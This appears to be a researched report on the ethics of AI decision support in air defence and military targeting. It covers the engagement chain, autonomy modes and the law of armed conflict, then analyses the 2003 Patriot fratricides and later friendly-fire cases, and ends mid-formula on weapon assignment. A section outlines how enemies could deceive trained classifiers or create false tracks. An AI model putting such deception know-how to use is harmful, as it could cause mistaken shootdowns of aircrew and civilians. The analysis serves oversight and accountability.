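# Ethical concerns about AI decision support in air defence and military targeting, and how organisations define and address them

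## How an air defence engagement is decided and where AI advises

Air defence protects people, bases, ships and cities against aircraft, missiles and drones. Its crews must decide, often within minutes, what a radar has picked up, whether it is dangerous and whether to shoot it down. Software has helped them for decades, and much of the newer software uses artificial intelligence (AI). AI decision support is software that uses AI to inform or recommend a military decision that a person formally makes. It may label a radar contact as a probable hostile drone, move it to the top of a list, or propose a missile to fire at it.

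Most of the ethical difficulty arises because a human's approval may be only a formality. A person with ten seconds and a crowded screen may approve whatever the software proposes, and if the missile then hits an airliner, it is hard to say who chose that outcome. Defence ministries, engineers and philosophers have tried to state such concerns precisely, turn them into design requirements and make particular people answerable for them. The problem first arose in air and missile defence. Software that recommends targets for air strikes raises related questions under quite different conditions.

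Wood, Robbins and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Saying "AI"*, trace decision support software back to the 1970s, when it ran on decision trees that specialists wrote by hand. Developers now more often train a model to find patterns in data. An engineer can read a hand-written rule, whereas a trained model depends wholly on its training data, as Johnson points out in *Safety in AI-Enabled Warfare Decision Aids* (2022). Air defence was heavily automated long before machine learning arrived, so many of the ethical questions would exist without it.

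### One track from detection to assessment

Suppose that a jet-propelled drone is flying at 500 kilometres an hour towards a town with a power station.

Detection turns radar echoes, heat, engine noise and camera images into a contact, which marks an object at a certain place and time. AI can help to distinguish a small drone from birds, rain and ground echoes. Tracking then joins successive contacts into a track, the sensor system's record of one moving object's position, speed, course and presumed identity. Where several radars cover the same sky, the software also has to work out which contacts belong to the same object, and trained models can help when the sensors disagree. Mistakes at this stage affect later decisions, because defenders may waste an interceptor on a drone that was tracked twice or let one through that was merged into another's track.

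Identification uses the track, any radio reply from the aircraft, flight plans, flight behaviour and images to label the aircraft as hostile, friendly, civilian or unknown. AI can recognise shapes in images or compare the flight path with known patterns. Errors at this step have killed airline passengers and allied aircrew. *A method of Risk Analysis and threat management using analytic hierarchy process* (2026) lists recognising intent as a separate task from classification. This separation is sensible because sensors measure speed and course, but a person or system must infer what the pilot or whoever sent the drone intends to do.

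Threat evaluation uses the speed, course and type of each hostile track, along with a list of defended places, to rank the tracks by the harm they are likely to do and how soon. Johnson presents simulations by Daniel Edwards, a student at the US Naval Postgraduate School, of a ship that uses a laser against a swarm of drones. The ship won 106 of 161 runs (66 percent) when it shot at the nearest drone first, and 100 of 112 (89 percent) when it shot at the armed drone first. Edwards also trained three kinds of model to predict whether the ship would win under each rule, and their predictions were correct in 77 to 97 percent of the 34 or 35 runs in each test. The samples are small. The gain of 23 percentage points came from a better rule, which a crew could adopt without AI if its sensors could identify the armed drone.

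Weapon assignment pairs weapons with threats, based on the ranking, the stock of interceptors and guns, and each weapon's range and chance of a hit. If one interceptor has a 70 percent chance of destroying the drone, two that work independently have a 91 percent chance, but the second is then unavailable for other threats. Ten interceptors, each free to go to any of ten threats, can be assigned in ten billion ways. *Generalized Intelligence for Tactical Decision-Making* (2025), which describes the use of a large language model for this step, cites the standard result that the problem is NP-complete, which roughly means that no known method solves every large case quickly.

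Simple methods of allocating fire can work as well as sophisticated ones, though. *Meeting Uncertain Threats with Feedback* (2026) is a mathematical study of a defender who sees the results only after each round of fire. Spreading fire evenly over the threats is the best policy when the threats are alike or when the defender can fire little in each round. If the threats differ but firepower grows at least as fast as their number, an even spread takes at most a fixed number of rounds more than the best policy to clear them. A more sophisticated method helps most when threats differ in difficulty and the defender knows how they differ.

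The next step is approval. The officer considers the recommendation, the evidence on the screen and the standing orders, then decides whether to fire, wait or choose another option. AI can show alternatives, a confidence figure or the time left. If the officer decides to fire, the system sends the target's predicted position to the interceptor, which may use its own AI to home in. The last step is assessment, which uses radar and camera data from after the intercept to classify the result as "destroyed", "missed" or "unclear". AI can help to distinguish falling wreckage from a drone that is still flying. If the interceptor misses, the track goes back to weapon assignment with less time left.

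The drone covers about 140 metres a second. Suppose the crew wants to hit it at least 10 kilometres from the town, and the interceptor needs 40 seconds to get there. If the radar finds the drone at 30 kilometres, the crew has a little over 100 seconds between detection and launch, but only about three seconds if hills hide the drone until 16 kilometres.

The engagement process can fail at any step. Johnson cites a classification of failures from a study of battle management aids for air and missile defence: equipment breaks down, the AI mistakes a hostile object for a harmless one or cannot handle several threats, an operator misreads the interface, or an enemy deliberately causes a recognition error.

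### Approval, veto and automatic fire

Forces can run this chain in three modes. In the first, usually called human "in the loop", a person must approve each shot. In the second, "on the loop", the system proceeds by itself while a person watches and can veto. In the third, "out of the loop", the system fires without further human action at whatever falls within limits that people set beforehand, such as an area, a period and a type of target. The Congressional Research Service (2026) equates this third mode with full autonomy.

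The US Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) distinguishes autonomous from semi-autonomous weapons by whether an operator selects the targets. An autonomous weapon, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. If it is designed so that an operator can step in and end an engagement before the damage becomes unacceptable, it is an operator-supervised autonomous weapon, which still counts as autonomous. A semi-autonomous weapon engages only the targets, or the specific group of targets, that an operator has selected. Its software may still find, track and identify potential targets, rank the selected ones and time the shot, as long as the operator keeps control of the selection. The distinction therefore depends on whether that control is real, which is the subject of the debate about meaningful human control.

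The same air defence software can be decision support or part of an autonomous weapon, depending on a setting. The U.S. Army's 1987 manual for the Patriot missile system describes automatic and semiautomatic engagement modes, and automatic and manual identification modes. The radar, computers and missiles are the same in all of them. In the semiautomatic engagement mode, a firing solution is advice to an operator, while in the automatic mode the same solution leads to a launch.

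The Department of Defense considers all the modes a weapon has, not only the one in use. Senior officials must approve autonomous weapons, including those with both kinds of mode, before formal development and again before fielding. However, an exemption that is important for air defence covers operator-supervised weapons that engage materiel targets to stop time-critical or saturation attacks on crewed platforms or on installations with personnel. The policy is therefore least restrictive when time is short and the target is an object.

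As Horowitz (2025) points out in *Autonomous Weapon Systems*, the directive also does not require a human in the loop, though many believe it does. It requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", a phrase that American diplomats have described as deliberately flexible. In June 2026 the White House ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days, but no revised text appears to be public.

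Critics disagree about what the update should do. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* treats autonomy as a matter of permission as well as capability. Its example is the Altius, a drone from the American company Anduril, which can reportedly carry out a whole mission alone but whose operator must still approve each attack. *Defining Autonomy* (2026), from the Washington think tank CSIS, would instead count software as an autonomous weapon if, once activated, it can select and engage targets without a person. The proposal addresses a real gap, since the directive excludes systems that are not weapon systems, and these may include planning software. But if capability were the only test, Patriot in its semiautomatic mode would be an autonomous weapon, and readers could no longer tell from the label whether a person approved the shot.

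### The law and the orders

Three rules of the law of armed conflict recur in every later argument. Distinction requires forces to direct attacks only at fighters and military objects. Proportionality forbids an attack if the expected civilian harm would be excessive compared with the concrete military advantage. The rule of precautions requires those who plan or decide on an attack to do what is feasible to verify the target, to choose means that spare civilians, and to call off the attack if the target proves to be civilian or the harm excessive.

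Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, a 1977 treaty that the United States has signed but not ratified, contains the rules of distinction, proportionality and precautions. Its definition of "attack" covers violence against an adversary in defence as well as in offence, so shooting down the drone is legally an attack. Distinction requires considering whether the track might be an airliner. Proportionality requires weighing wreckage falling on the suburbs against an explosion at the power station. Precautions may mean spending twenty of the hundred seconds on a second look with a camera.

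Rules of engagement are orders that specify when and against what a force may fire. They can be stricter than the law but not looser. Western forces commonly express part of them as a weapon control status. Under "weapons free" a crew may fire at anything it has not identified as friendly, under "weapons tight" only at what it has identified as hostile, and under "weapons hold" only in self-defence or on a direct order. Whether a crew may fire at something the software labels "unknown" therefore depends on the status in force, which can change from one day to the next.

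U.S. Air Force doctrine treats self-defence as a right inherent in all rules of engagement, but special instructions determine whether it extends to the defence of others. That could decide whether a battery on "weapons hold" may fire at a drone heading for the town rather than for the battery. Commanders settle such questions before any track appears, when they also place the launchers and list what to protect. The U.S. Army's manual on air and missile defence calls this preparatory work "force operations" and separates it from the "engagement operations" that follow. When a system fires within preset limits, people have to exercise much of their judgement during the preparatory work.

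### How planned strikes differ

A planned air strike follows similar steps of finding and identifying a target, matching a weapon to it and approving the attack, but analysts may have hours or days to assemble evidence about a building or a person. Lawyers can review that evidence, and the commander can usually postpone the strike. The targets are people and the places where they live and work, whereas the incoming objects in air defence are mostly missiles and drones with nobody aboard.

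Holding fire also has different consequences in the two settings. If an air defence crew hesitates over a real missile, people it has a duty to protect may die, whereas a commander who hesitates over a planned strike usually loses a military opportunity. A persuasive argument for fast automatic fire against an incoming missile therefore does not necessarily apply to a strike on a house. This difference does not always hold, because air defence crews also encounter crewed aircraft and airliners, and some strikes target a launcher that is about to fire.

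Military planners are nevertheless applying the argument from speed to strikes as well. NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg story, reports that American joint targeting doctrine, revised in April 2026 but not publicly released, anticipates systems in which AI initiates actions and people monitor them. The doctrine also warns of "serious moral and legal dilemmas". A Pentagon official replied that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions. Given what Horowitz found in the directive, that reply is better read as a description of practice than as a policy requirement.

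### The military case for AI advice

The best reason to use AI in air defence is the number of objects that crews must track. According to CSIS, Russia launched about 5,300 Shahed-type attack drones and 222 cruise and ballistic missiles in its campaign against Ukrainian cities in October 2025, an average of about 170 drones a day. They do not arrive evenly, because attackers deliberately saturate a defence by sending more objects than its crews can sort or its launchers can engage. An overloaded crew can miss a missile among the drones or fire at the wrong object. If software can filter out birds, merge duplicate tracks and rank the fastest threat first, it can speed up the work and also give the officer more time to judge doubtful cases.

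Communication is another source of delay. Ukrainian units sometimes still pass operational decisions by chat app or telephone, according to Military Times' *Dutch firm uses AI to help drone systems 'talk' on Ukraine's battlefield* (2026), and automating those exchanges saves minutes between detecting a drone and trying to shoot it down. For the imaginary drone above, a minute is most of the time available, so lives plausibly depend on that saving. However, an ordinary data link would deliver much of it without any AI recommendation, because a good part of the saving comes from connecting radars, screens and launchers that did not exchange data before.

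### Systems and trials of 2025 and 2026

India's Akashteer is among the largest systems in service that its backers describe as AI-enabled. The basic facts about it are reasonably well established. The state-owned company Bharat Electronics makes it under a 2023 contract worth 1,982 crore rupees (about $212 million). It connects the army's air defence radars and command posts to form a single picture, links that picture to the air force's and navy's networks, and passes it down to the smallest units. The army began receiving Akashteer in 2024, had 107 of the 455 units on order by that November, and used it during the fighting with Pakistan in May 2025.

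Press accounts also say that Akashteer shot down every drone, a "100% kill rate", and that it launches attacks on its own. Verifying the first claim would require an independent count of launches and hits, and the claim would still credit the software with the work of the guns and missiles. The second claim seems inconsistent with the system's official designation as a control and reporting system. If the second claim is true, Akashteer is more than decision support, and its ethical assessment changes.

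The Dutch company Intelic tested its Nexus software at a disused airbase in late September 2026. According to Military Times, Nexus combined several radars, sensors and cameras to identify a mock enemy drone, a reconnaissance drone confirmed the result by image recognition, and a person made the final decision to launch the interceptor, which hit its target. The chief executive, Maurits Korthals Altes, said the process could be fully autonomous and that a commander sometimes has only a few seconds to decide. The article describes only one interception, of a cooperative target, which is too little evidence to estimate how often Nexus would mistake a friendly drone for an enemy one. American forces have a comparable product, the Integrated Battle Command System, which connects sensors and weapons and advises on which to use. Its maker, Northrop Grumman, wants to improve the AI in it, according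 to Shephard's *Northrop Grumman pushing ahead with smaller Integrated Battle Command System*.

The US Air Force, which has published more figures than most, tested the matching of weapons to targets in summer 2025, in the second of its DASH experiments. These experiments concern battle management in general, not only air defence. Seven teams built tools within two weeks. *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy* (2025), from the Department of War (formerly the Department of Defense), reports that the tools made recommendations in under ten seconds, produced thirty times as many options as human teams, and were about as accurate as people. Two companies each generated more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour.

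Generating more plans is of doubtful value when many of them are invalid. One tool's recommendations were valid 70 percent of the time, though a single adjustment would have raised that above 90. At 70 percent, a batch of 6,000 plans would contain 1,800 invalid ones that somebody would have to find and remove. *Air Force Grapples with Limitations of AI*, in Air & Space Forces Magazine, quotes Major General Robert Claude, who helps to oversee the programme, as telling a conference that the machine's plans "weren't necessarily completely viable".

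The AI tools did better in the third experiment, in September 2025. *Human-machine teaming in battle management* (Henley, 2026), an Air Force account, reports that human crews took about 19 minutes to produce plans, 48 percent of which were workable, while the tools took under a minute and reached 97 percent. The human figure matters because critics sometimes compare AI advice with a faultless officer. But comparing 97 percent with 48 percent favours the software, because it sets the best tool against typical human performance. Staff also entered the weather by hand because the simulation could not handle it properly. Breaking Defense (2026) concludes more cautiously that at least one of the algorithms made fewer errors than the people did.

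In May 2026 the Air Force chained together three tools for the first time. The tools, each from a different team, identified objects, matched weapons to them and generated plans. One officer said his crew had needed 50 minutes to an hour for a single tasking and could now finish five or six in that time. According to DefenseScoop's *Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools* (2026), the analysis was still under way, and the colonel in charge spoke only of initial trends. A chain of tools can be less reliable than any one of them. If each of three tools is right 95 percent of the time and their errors are independent, all three are right in about 86 percent of cases. An officer who sees only the final plan may have no sign that the first tool mislabelled the aircraft.

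## Telling hostile aircraft from friendly and civilian ones

A wrong identity is the most dangerous error in the chain, because every later step uses the label without checking it. If a friendly jet is labelled as a missile and the later steps work well, threat evaluation will rank it near the top and weapon assignment will choose the best interceptor to destroy it.

### The evidence for an identity

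Crews and software infer whose side an aircraft is on from several kinds of evidence, which fail in different ways.

The most direct way to identify an aircraft is to send it a coded radio signal from the ground, which its transponder answers automatically. Armed forces call this identification friend or foe (IFF), and civilian air traffic controllers use the same technique. A correct encrypted reply is strong evidence that an aircraft is friendly, but the lack of a reply is much weaker evidence that it is hostile, because a friendly transponder may have lost power or the air defence battery may lack the right codes. The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the US Secretary of Defense, found that the encrypted mode "performed very poorly" in the 2003 Iraq war. Many training exercises had already shown the weakness, and the panel was puzzled that nobody had fixed it.

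Speed, height and course also help. A ballistic missile falls steeply and an airliner cruises level, but a jet descending towards a runway near a radar can look for a while like a missile diving at that radar. Air corridors, which are routes reserved for friendly or civilian traffic, fail when a pilot strays, when the planner does not know where the missile batteries are, or when an enemy flies along one. Data links let ships, aircraft and batteries share the positions they hold, but the links can drop out. Visual identification, by a pilot or a camera, requires enough light and time and a short enough distance.

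Learned classifiers, the trained models that label tracks, rely on the same sensors and inherit their faults.

These sources can also fail together. A friendly aircraft returning with damage may lose its transponder, radio and data link at once, and may also stray from its corridor. A crew that treats these four signs as independent evidence will be far too confident that the aircraft is hostile.

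### Two errors and one threshold

Air defenders can mistakenly shoot down a friendly or civilian aircraft, or they can let an attacker through. The second error may have occurred in January 2024, when a drone killed American soldiers at Tower 22, a base in Jordan. *Drone that killed US troops may have been mistaken for friendly* (Baldor and Madhani, 2024) cites preliminary reports that the defenders may have mistaken it for a returning American drone. A stricter test for classifying aircraft as hostile prevents some mistaken shots but lets more attackers through, so reducing both errors requires better evidence.

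Suppose a track has probability p of being hostile, a real attacker would kill M people, and a mistaken shot would kill F. If only expected deaths count and every shot hits, firing is better when p × M exceeds (1 − p) × F, or equivalently when p exceeds F / (F + M). If the track could be either an airliner with 150 people aboard or an attacker that would kill 50, the threshold is 75 percent. If the attacker would kill only five, the threshold rises to about 97 percent.

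If the track could be either a friendly jet with a crew of two or an attacker that would kill 50, the same formula gives a threshold of about 4 percent, so the defenders should fire even when the track is 96 percent likely to be their own aircraft. No air force could operate that way, so any acceptable threshold must reflect more than the number of expected deaths, including what a force owes its own aircrew, the legal duty to verify a target, and whether killing by mistake is worse than failing to prevent a killing. Choosing the threshold involves ethical judgements, even when an engineer enters it as a technical setting.

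Engineers usually choose the criteria for classifying an aircraft as hostile, and commanders write the rules of engagement, often months or years before a crew has to apply them. Some of these choices concern who should bear the risk. Larry Lewis of the Center for Naval Analyses, quoted in Brookings' *Understanding the errors introduced by military AI applications*, recommends accepting more danger to machines in exchange for time to take a second look. This tradeoff is attractive for an uncrewed vehicle but harder to accept for a missile battery, which has soldiers in it and people behind it who depend on its radar.

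### Why rare enemies make false alarms common

Even very accurate identification produces many wrong "hostile" labels when hostile objects are rare. In the first 30 days of the 2003 Iraq war, allied aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties (single flights by one aircraft), while nine Iraqi ballistic missiles threatened the areas that Patriot batteries defended.

Suppose the software wrongly labels 1 in 10,000 sorties as hostile and correctly labels 99 percent of missiles. These rates are illustrative and do not come from Patriot data. Over 41,000 sorties and 9 missiles, the software would raise 41,000 × 0.0001 = 4.1 false alarms and 9 × 0.99 = 8.9 true ones, so nearly a third of its 13 "hostile" labels would be wrong. The table varies one assumption at a time.

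| Illustrative case | False alarms | True alarms | Missiles missed | Share of alarms that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 41,000 sorties, 9 missiles | 4.1 | 8.9 | 0.1 | 32% |
| 900 missiles instead of 9 | 4.1 | 891 | 9 | 0.5% |
| False alarms ten times rarer | 0.4 | 8.9 | 0.1 | 4% |
| A second check that rejects 90% of false alarms and 5% of true ones | 0.4 | 8.5 | 0.5 | 5% |

A crew that fires at every alarm is almost always right when there are 900 missiles in the sky, but when there are nine, the same crew using the same software hits a friendly aircraft about once in every three shots. A rule such as "trust the system" can therefore be sound in one war and reckless in another. The second check spares nearly four friendly aircraft on average, but it lets through about half a missile instead of a tenth of one. Whether that trade-off is worthwhile depends on what the missile carries,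 and in 2003 the allies feared chemical warheads.

The example also understates the risk of software error, because it counts only one chance of error per sortie. Some 60 Patriot batteries watched those flights, many of them repeatedly. The Defense Science Board put the possible sightings of friendly aircraft in the millions, and with that many sightings even a very improbable failure is likely to happen somewhere.

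### The Tornado

The British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the Royal Air Force inquiry into the accident, which happened on the night of 22 March 2003. The Tornado was the second of a pair returning from Iraq to Ali Al Salem air base in Kuwait.

As the pilot began to descend, an American Patriot battery was watching for ballistic missiles. Its screen showed the symbol for an anti-radiation missile, a type that homes in on radar emissions, apparently heading straight for the battery. The crew sent an IFF query and got no answer. They had about one minute to decide whether to fire. The track met every criterion, the rules of engagement allowed self-defence against such missiles, and they fired. The Patriot missile struck the Tornado at about 18,000 feet and killed both of its crew instantly.

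The system misclassified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile because its criteria were too broad. Engineers had based them on the many anti-radiation missiles available worldwide rather than those Iraq was likely to have, and a jet descending towards the base fitted them. The inquiry thought the system would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed if the crew had waited. But the crew had been trained to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, and their training had not concentrated on spotting false alarms.

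Several cross-checks were missing. The Tornado's transponder had a fault, most likely a power failure that triggered no cockpit warning, and the inquiry found no firm evidence that it had answered any query during the mission. The battery could send encrypted queries but had not loaded the codes for the simpler unencrypted mode. Its communications equipment was still in transit from the United States, so it could reach its headquarters only through a radio relay with a neighbouring battery and could not see the wider air picture. The inquiry calls this "autonomous" operation, meaning that the battery was working without its usual links, not that the computer launched the missile. The pilot had followed the published procedure for returning aircraft, but the people who planned it had not taken account of where the Patriot batteries were.

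### The F/A-18

In response to the Tornado's loss, commanders had batteries keep their launchers on standby. A battery could then stay in automatic mode but couldn't fire until someone returned a launcher to "ready", which was supposed to allow time to check again. In *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017), John Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory who led the Army's later study of the crews, describes what went wrong.

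In early April 2003, electromagnetic interference between radars produced a false ballistic missile track. To prepare, the tactical director at battalion headquarters ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." But the battalion's batteries were in automatic mode against ballistic missiles, so the first launcher to become ready fired. Near the end of its flight, the interceptor switched on its own seeker to find the missile, found a US Navy F/A-18 instead, and killed the pilot. Hawley doubts that the launch crew knew they had fired at an aircraft.

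According to a 2019 Center for Naval Analyses study cited by Brookings, Patriot wrongly recommended firing, and the operator approved "without independent scrutiny of the information available to him". This account and Hawley's may describe different people in the same chain of command, but the difference matters because in Hawley's, nobody decided to shoot at anything in particular. The safeguard itself turned an order to prepare into an order to fire.

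### What the investigators blamed

*Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) reports that the US military's investigation blamed the Tornado's failed transponder and found that the missile crew had fired within the rules and without negligence. The British inquiry agreed that an encrypted reply would have prevented the engagement. But a failed transponder does not explain both shootdowns well, because the missile that hit the F/A-18 was launched at a false track, which no reply from the aircraft could have corrected.

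The Defense Science Board identified three shortfalls. The first was the weak IFF. The second was that the air defence systems did not share and match their tracks as planners had assumed, which could leave a battery "very much alone". Third, the board judged Patriot's operating philosophy, displays and software a poor match for that war. The largely automatic protocol suited heavy missile attacks, but friendly flights outnumbered enemy missiles by more than 4,000 to one. The board recommended safe return corridors and more operator control. It still called Patriot's missile defence a substantial success. The batteries engaged all nine missiles, eight of them successfully and the ninth probably so, and none caused damage or deaths among the allies.

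*Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, an Army Research Laboratory report (Hawley, 2007), traces the failures back to "undisciplined automation", meaning that designers automated what they could and left the rest to the crew without checking whether people could do it. Operational tests had already shown that Patriot misclassified tracks, but the developers did not fully correct the problem and crew training did not cover it. Apparent success against Iraqi Scud missiles in 1991 encouraged a culture of trusting the system without question. The Army also tended to put inexperienced people in key positions and train them through drills that rewarded routine.

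Patriot's designers adapted its automatic mode from Safeguard, a 1970s system for stopping nuclear missiles at the edge of space, where there was little friendly traffic to hit and the risk of a mistake mattered less. In a 1992 working paper, Hawley warned against relying on that mode. A member of the Army's investigating team later told him that the paper "predicted everything that happened".

Hawley's diagnosis is the most convincing because it covers both shootdowns and explains why each crew behaved as its training intended. It also partly vindicates his own advice, so it should be read with some care, though the Defense Science Board reached similar conclusions about automation and trust. Hawley does not reject automation, and *The Human Side of Automation* (Hawley, Mares and Giammanco, 2005) argues that modern air defence is too fast and complex to run without it.

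Hawley's 2007 paper gives Patriot's fratricide rate in the war as 18 percent of engagements. American batteries fired in 11 engagements, of which nine were against missiles and two hit allied aircraft. The figure is the share of shooting decisions that were wrong. The risk to a friendly pilot was much lower, at two losses in about 41,000 sorties, or roughly 1 in 20,000. With only 11 engagements, the 18 percent is also an imprecise estimate of Patriot's error rate, with a standard 95 percent confidence interval of about 2 to 52 percent. It also depends on the scale of the Iraqi attack, since a heavier one would have lowered the percentage without any improvement in the software.

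The remedies also had drawbacks and gaps. After a Patriot shot down the F/A-18, the US Air Force withdrew the Patriot units' authority to fire without its permission, even in self-defence. Ballistic missiles often arrive too quickly for crews to get permission, as Hawley points out, but luckily no more came. According to Brookings, the Army's manual later required manual mode against aircraft, while crews typically still engaged ballistic and anti-radiation missiles automatically. That rule protects an aircraft only if the system classifies it as an aircraft. In 2003 Patriot classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile and the false track as a ballistic missile, so the rule would not have applied to either.

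### Mistaken shootdowns since 2003

In the best-documented recent case, serious errors occurred with little automatic decision-making. In December 2024, the US cruiser Gettysburg fired two missiles at F/A-18s that were returning to the aircraft carrier Harry S. Truman in the Red Sea. One missile hit a jet after its two crew members had ejected. The other passed one or two plane-lengths behind a second jet. The cruiser's crew had also targeted a third jet but did not fire at it.

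Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025) describes the Navy's investigation. Link 16, the data link between the ships and jets, and the identification friend or foe (IFF) system had both worked badly for weeks. On the night of the shooting, Link 16 was down for about three hours. Commanders reassigned some returning jets to air defence, which surprised Gettysburg's captain, and observers on the ship believed that all friendly aircraft had landed. The two jets Gettysburg fired on were labelled "unknown" rather than "friendly". A military lawyer with the strike group noticed friendly tracks where the ship had reported a cruise missile, and someone called over the radio, "Stop shooting at us." The responsible watch officer gave no order to cease fire for almost five minutes.

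Breaking Defense (2025) reports that investigators criticised the crew's over-reliance on the ship's technology but put most blame on the captain, whose decision to fire they called "neither reasonable nor prudent" given all the information available. The Navy's public summary, U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025), mentions poor joint training, weak backup on the cruiser and a lack of cohesion in the group, but not the faulty equipment. This omission is significant because better-trained sailors would still have seen a misleading picture. Automation contributed to that picture and to the crew's misplaced trust in it.

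The cause of the 2026 losses is less clear. On 2 March three American F-15Es went down over Kuwait, and *Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait; Pilots Safe* (2026), a statement by CENTCOM, the US command for the region, attributed the losses to Kuwaiti air defences. This suggests a ground battery, but Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Aircraft Suspected of Shooting Down US F-15s* cites people familiar with the case who suspected a Kuwaiti fighter. A former American fighter pilot told the magazine that the normal procedure is to query the transponder and, if there is no friendly reply, to go and look. According to a Wall Street Journal account relayed by the Romanian broadcaster Antena 3 in *Un pilot kuweitian e cel care a doborât, de unul singur* (2026), one pilot fired three missiles after Kuwaiti forces had declared the jets hostile on radar. Binnie (2026)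 reports in *Iranian F-5 pilots claim credit for Kuwaiti friendly fire shootdowns* that Iranian pilots claim their own intrusion caused the confusion, but they have an obvious interest in taking credit. None of these accounts attributes any role to automation.

On 4 December 2026 an American F-16 pilot ejected near the Strait of Hormuz because of "incorrect targeting by another U.S. aircraft", according to US Central Command's preliminary assessment. A full investigation continues (Slayton, 2026, *F-16 that crashed in Strait of Hormuz went down after ‘incorrect targeting’*). An unnamed official told reporters that near misses were common and that American aircraft had to get so close to drones and missiles that "it's hard to tell what's what" (IBTimes UK, 2026, *Intercepts Show Iranians Confused Over Who Downed US F-16*). Russia may have had a similar loss in October, when a fighter reportedly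 shot down a Russian Mi-8 helicopter during a drone attack and killed its crew of three. *Three killed after Russian Su-35 downs Mi-8 helicopter in Voronezh Region* (The Insider, 2026) bases this account on pro-war Telegram channels, which say the pilot mistook the helicopter for a drone.

Airliners are still at risk of being mistaken for hostile aircraft. The cruiser USS Vincennes shot one down in 1988, and an Iranian battery destroyed a Ukrainian airliner near Tehran in January 2020, killing all 176 people aboard. Iran's civil aviation authority reported that the battery's crew had not realigned the radar after moving, so the airliner seemed to be flying in a quite different direction. Denmark may have come close to a disaster in September 2025, with no sophisticated system involved. sUAS News' *‘They just shot at a plane’* (2026) reports that soldiers guarding a training area at Borris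 fired 43 shots at what they believed was a drone. They said the object flew at 150 to 200 metres, about ten minutes after an airliner had passed at 2,800 metres. The Danish military has since conceded that the soldiers fired earlier than it first reported, possibly as the airliner passed, according to Antena 3's *Danemarca ar fi încercat să doboare un avion de pasageri*.

In several of these cases people expected an attack, and in Kuwait, the Red Sea and the Strait of Hormuz real attacks had just taken place. Operators would still be under that pressure without automation. The pressure is a fair argument for software that keeps checking for signs that an aircraft is friendly when frightened people are focused on finding a threat.

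### What machine learning changes

Machine learning could improve identification, though trained models have weaknesses of their own. In 2003, Patriot's criteria were programmed descriptions of flight behaviour. A trained model can weigh a radar echo, an image and a flight path together, and might have distinguished a Tornado from a much smaller missile. But Hawley noted in 2007 that Patriot's developers were already pursuing artificial intelligence to fix misclassification, while the system as a whole, including its crew, remained unreliable.

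One problem is unfamiliar input. Arthur Holland Michel of the UN Institute for Disarmament Research, quoted by Brookings, argues that a battlefield always varies more than the limited data used to build and test a system. An ordinary classifier divides its confidence among the categories it was trained on, so it may assign a new type of drone, or a friendly one with an enemy-style engine, to the nearest known category with high confidence. Designers can add an output for "none of these", but somebody still has to decide how a crew should respond to it, since Gettysburg fired on jets labelled "unknown".

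Deception is harder to guard against than accidents. Enemies can already fly like an airliner or send up decoys. If the defenders use a trained model, enemies can also search for features that affect its output but that a human observer would think unimportant. Small changes of this kind are known to fool image classifiers. An attacker could also make a friendly aircraft look hostile so that the defenders fire on it. In 2003, interference accidentally created a false missile track, and an enemy could try to create one deliberately.

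Poorly calibrated confidence scores are the least visible problem. A score is calibrated if about 90 percent of the tracks that receive a score of 90 percent really are hostile. A score that is calibrated in the laboratory can be wrong in the field simply because the mix of aircraft is different. The illustrative software above catches 99 percent of missiles and wrongly flags 1 friendly flight in 10,000. On a test set with equal numbers of missiles and friendly aircraft, 99.99 percent of its "hostile" labels are correct. Over Iraq in 2003, only 68 percent would have been. An engineer who put the test figure on the screen in good faith would have badly misled the officer reading it.

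Engineers can adjust a model's score for the expected mix of hostile, friendly and civilian aircraft, but someone has to estimate that mix, and it can change within an hour, as it did in the Red Sea when the jets returned between attacks. This adjustment does not fix models' tendency to be overconfident about inputs unlike their training data.

A trained model's mistakes are also harder to diagnose. The Royal Air Force inquiry could read Patriot's criteria for an anti-radiation missile and conclude that they were too broad. With a trained model, investigators would have to reconstruct the cause from its training data and tests. If every battery runs the same model, they are all likely to misidentify the same aircraft in the same way, so agreement from a neighbouring battery adds little. A useful check has to rest on different evidence, such as a flight plan, a camera or a call to the base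 where the aircraft is due to land.

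## Ranking threats and deciding what to protect

Once several tracks are labelled hostile, the defenders must decide which to stop first and with what. Software calculates an answer using a number for how much each defended place matters. Setting that number is a moral judgement, and the officer who approves the shot may never see the number.

### Scoring the threats

Threat scores usually combine capability and intent, as Roux and van Vuuren (2007) explain in *Threat evaluation and weapon assignment decision support*. Capability is the harm an aircraft could do, given its weapons, its distance and the size of its formation. Intent is harder to score because the software can only infer it.

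*A multiobjective approach towards weapon assignment in a ground-based air defence environment* (Lötter, Nieuwoudt and van Vuuren, 2013) simulates a raid in which a wrong inference could lead an officer to fire at decoys. Five aircraft approach two defended places. Two are decoys that fly straight overhead, while the other three come in by indirect routes and attack. Early in the raid, the decoys have threat scores of 0.91 and 0.92 out of 1, and the attackers have scores of 0.04 to 0.06. The software then offers the officer five options. Four involve firing at one or both decoys, at a cost of up to two million rand. The fifth, holding fire, is the right choice but ranks worst on the measure of threats stopped.

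### The assignment formula

The standard calculation for weapon assignment dates from the late 1950s. Norkin (2026), in *Probabilistic Weapon-Target Allocation Models for the Critical Infrastructure Protection*, writes it in a form equivalent to this:

minimise Σⱼ Vⱼ × Πᵢ (1 − pᵢⱼ)^xᵢⱼ

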